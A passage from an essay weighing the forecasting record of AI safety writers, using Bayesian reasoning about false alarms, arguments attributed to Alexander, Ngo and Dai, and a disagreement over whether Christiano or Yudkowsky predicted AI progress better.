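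A false alarm should reduce trust more when the warning gave disaster a higher probability. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that each step carries a 2% risk of disaster and that it carries none. Three safe steps multiply the odds for the risky theory by 0.98³, or about 0.94, so its probability falls only from 50% to 48.5%. If the claimed risk were instead 90% per step, three safe steps would multiply the odds by 0.1³, and the probability would fall from 50% to about 0.1%.

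Alexander accepts that some failed alarms should count against the person who raised them. His example is someone who predicts before each election that the winners will abolish democracy. Unlike the danger from the drug, that danger does not have to grow each time, so a person who keeps predicting it with high confidence deserves less and less trust. His defence of AI warnings therefore depends on the danger rising as AI becomes more capable. He thinks it would be surprising if AI still could not hack important systems or help terrorists in the year 2500.

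Others defend AI safety researchers by pointing to what they got right. In *What just happened?*, Ngo says early writers on AGI developed ideas with far more predictive power than those of mainstream machine learning. But these writers did not all make the same predictions. In the discussion of *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026*, a post about Yudkowsky's 2022 list of reasons for pessimism, participants disagree about whose forecasts were better. One said he would have made bad predictions if he had deferred to MIRI's writing as he understood it.

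Another participant thought Christiano was slightly ahead of Yudkowsky, and recalled that Christiano had lost a bet about the International Mathematical Olympiad. The participant also reported that Christiano now sees only a 40% chance of a slow takeoff, which Christiano defined as the world economy doubling over four years before it first doubles in one. Ngo considers Christiano vindicated because progress has been much slower than Yudkowsky originally predicted. Both assessments can be right, because being slower than Yudkowsky predicted is a much easier test to meet than Christiano's own definition.

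A good record on technology also does not guarantee a good record on strategy. Ngo praises the early writers' ideas about AGI but thinks the field's plan mostly pushed the world in the wrong direction. Similarly, all three claims in the tally that held rest on premises about when the technology might arrive, what methods could produce it and how it might behave. The two that came to nothing depended heavily on people. The overhang argument required investors and chipmakers to run into a limit, and the theory-first plan required theorists to finish before engineers built powerful AI.

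This pattern could easily be due to chance, since there are so few claims and the successes were chosen because they succeeded. But it suggests that an exemption from base rates is more plausible for claims about superintelligence itself, which may be unlike anything in the historical record, than for claims about how companies, officials and researchers will respond to it. Dai's argument depends mainly on how company leaders react to safety problems, so the past failures of plans that relied on predicting people are relevant to it, however unusual AI turns out to be.
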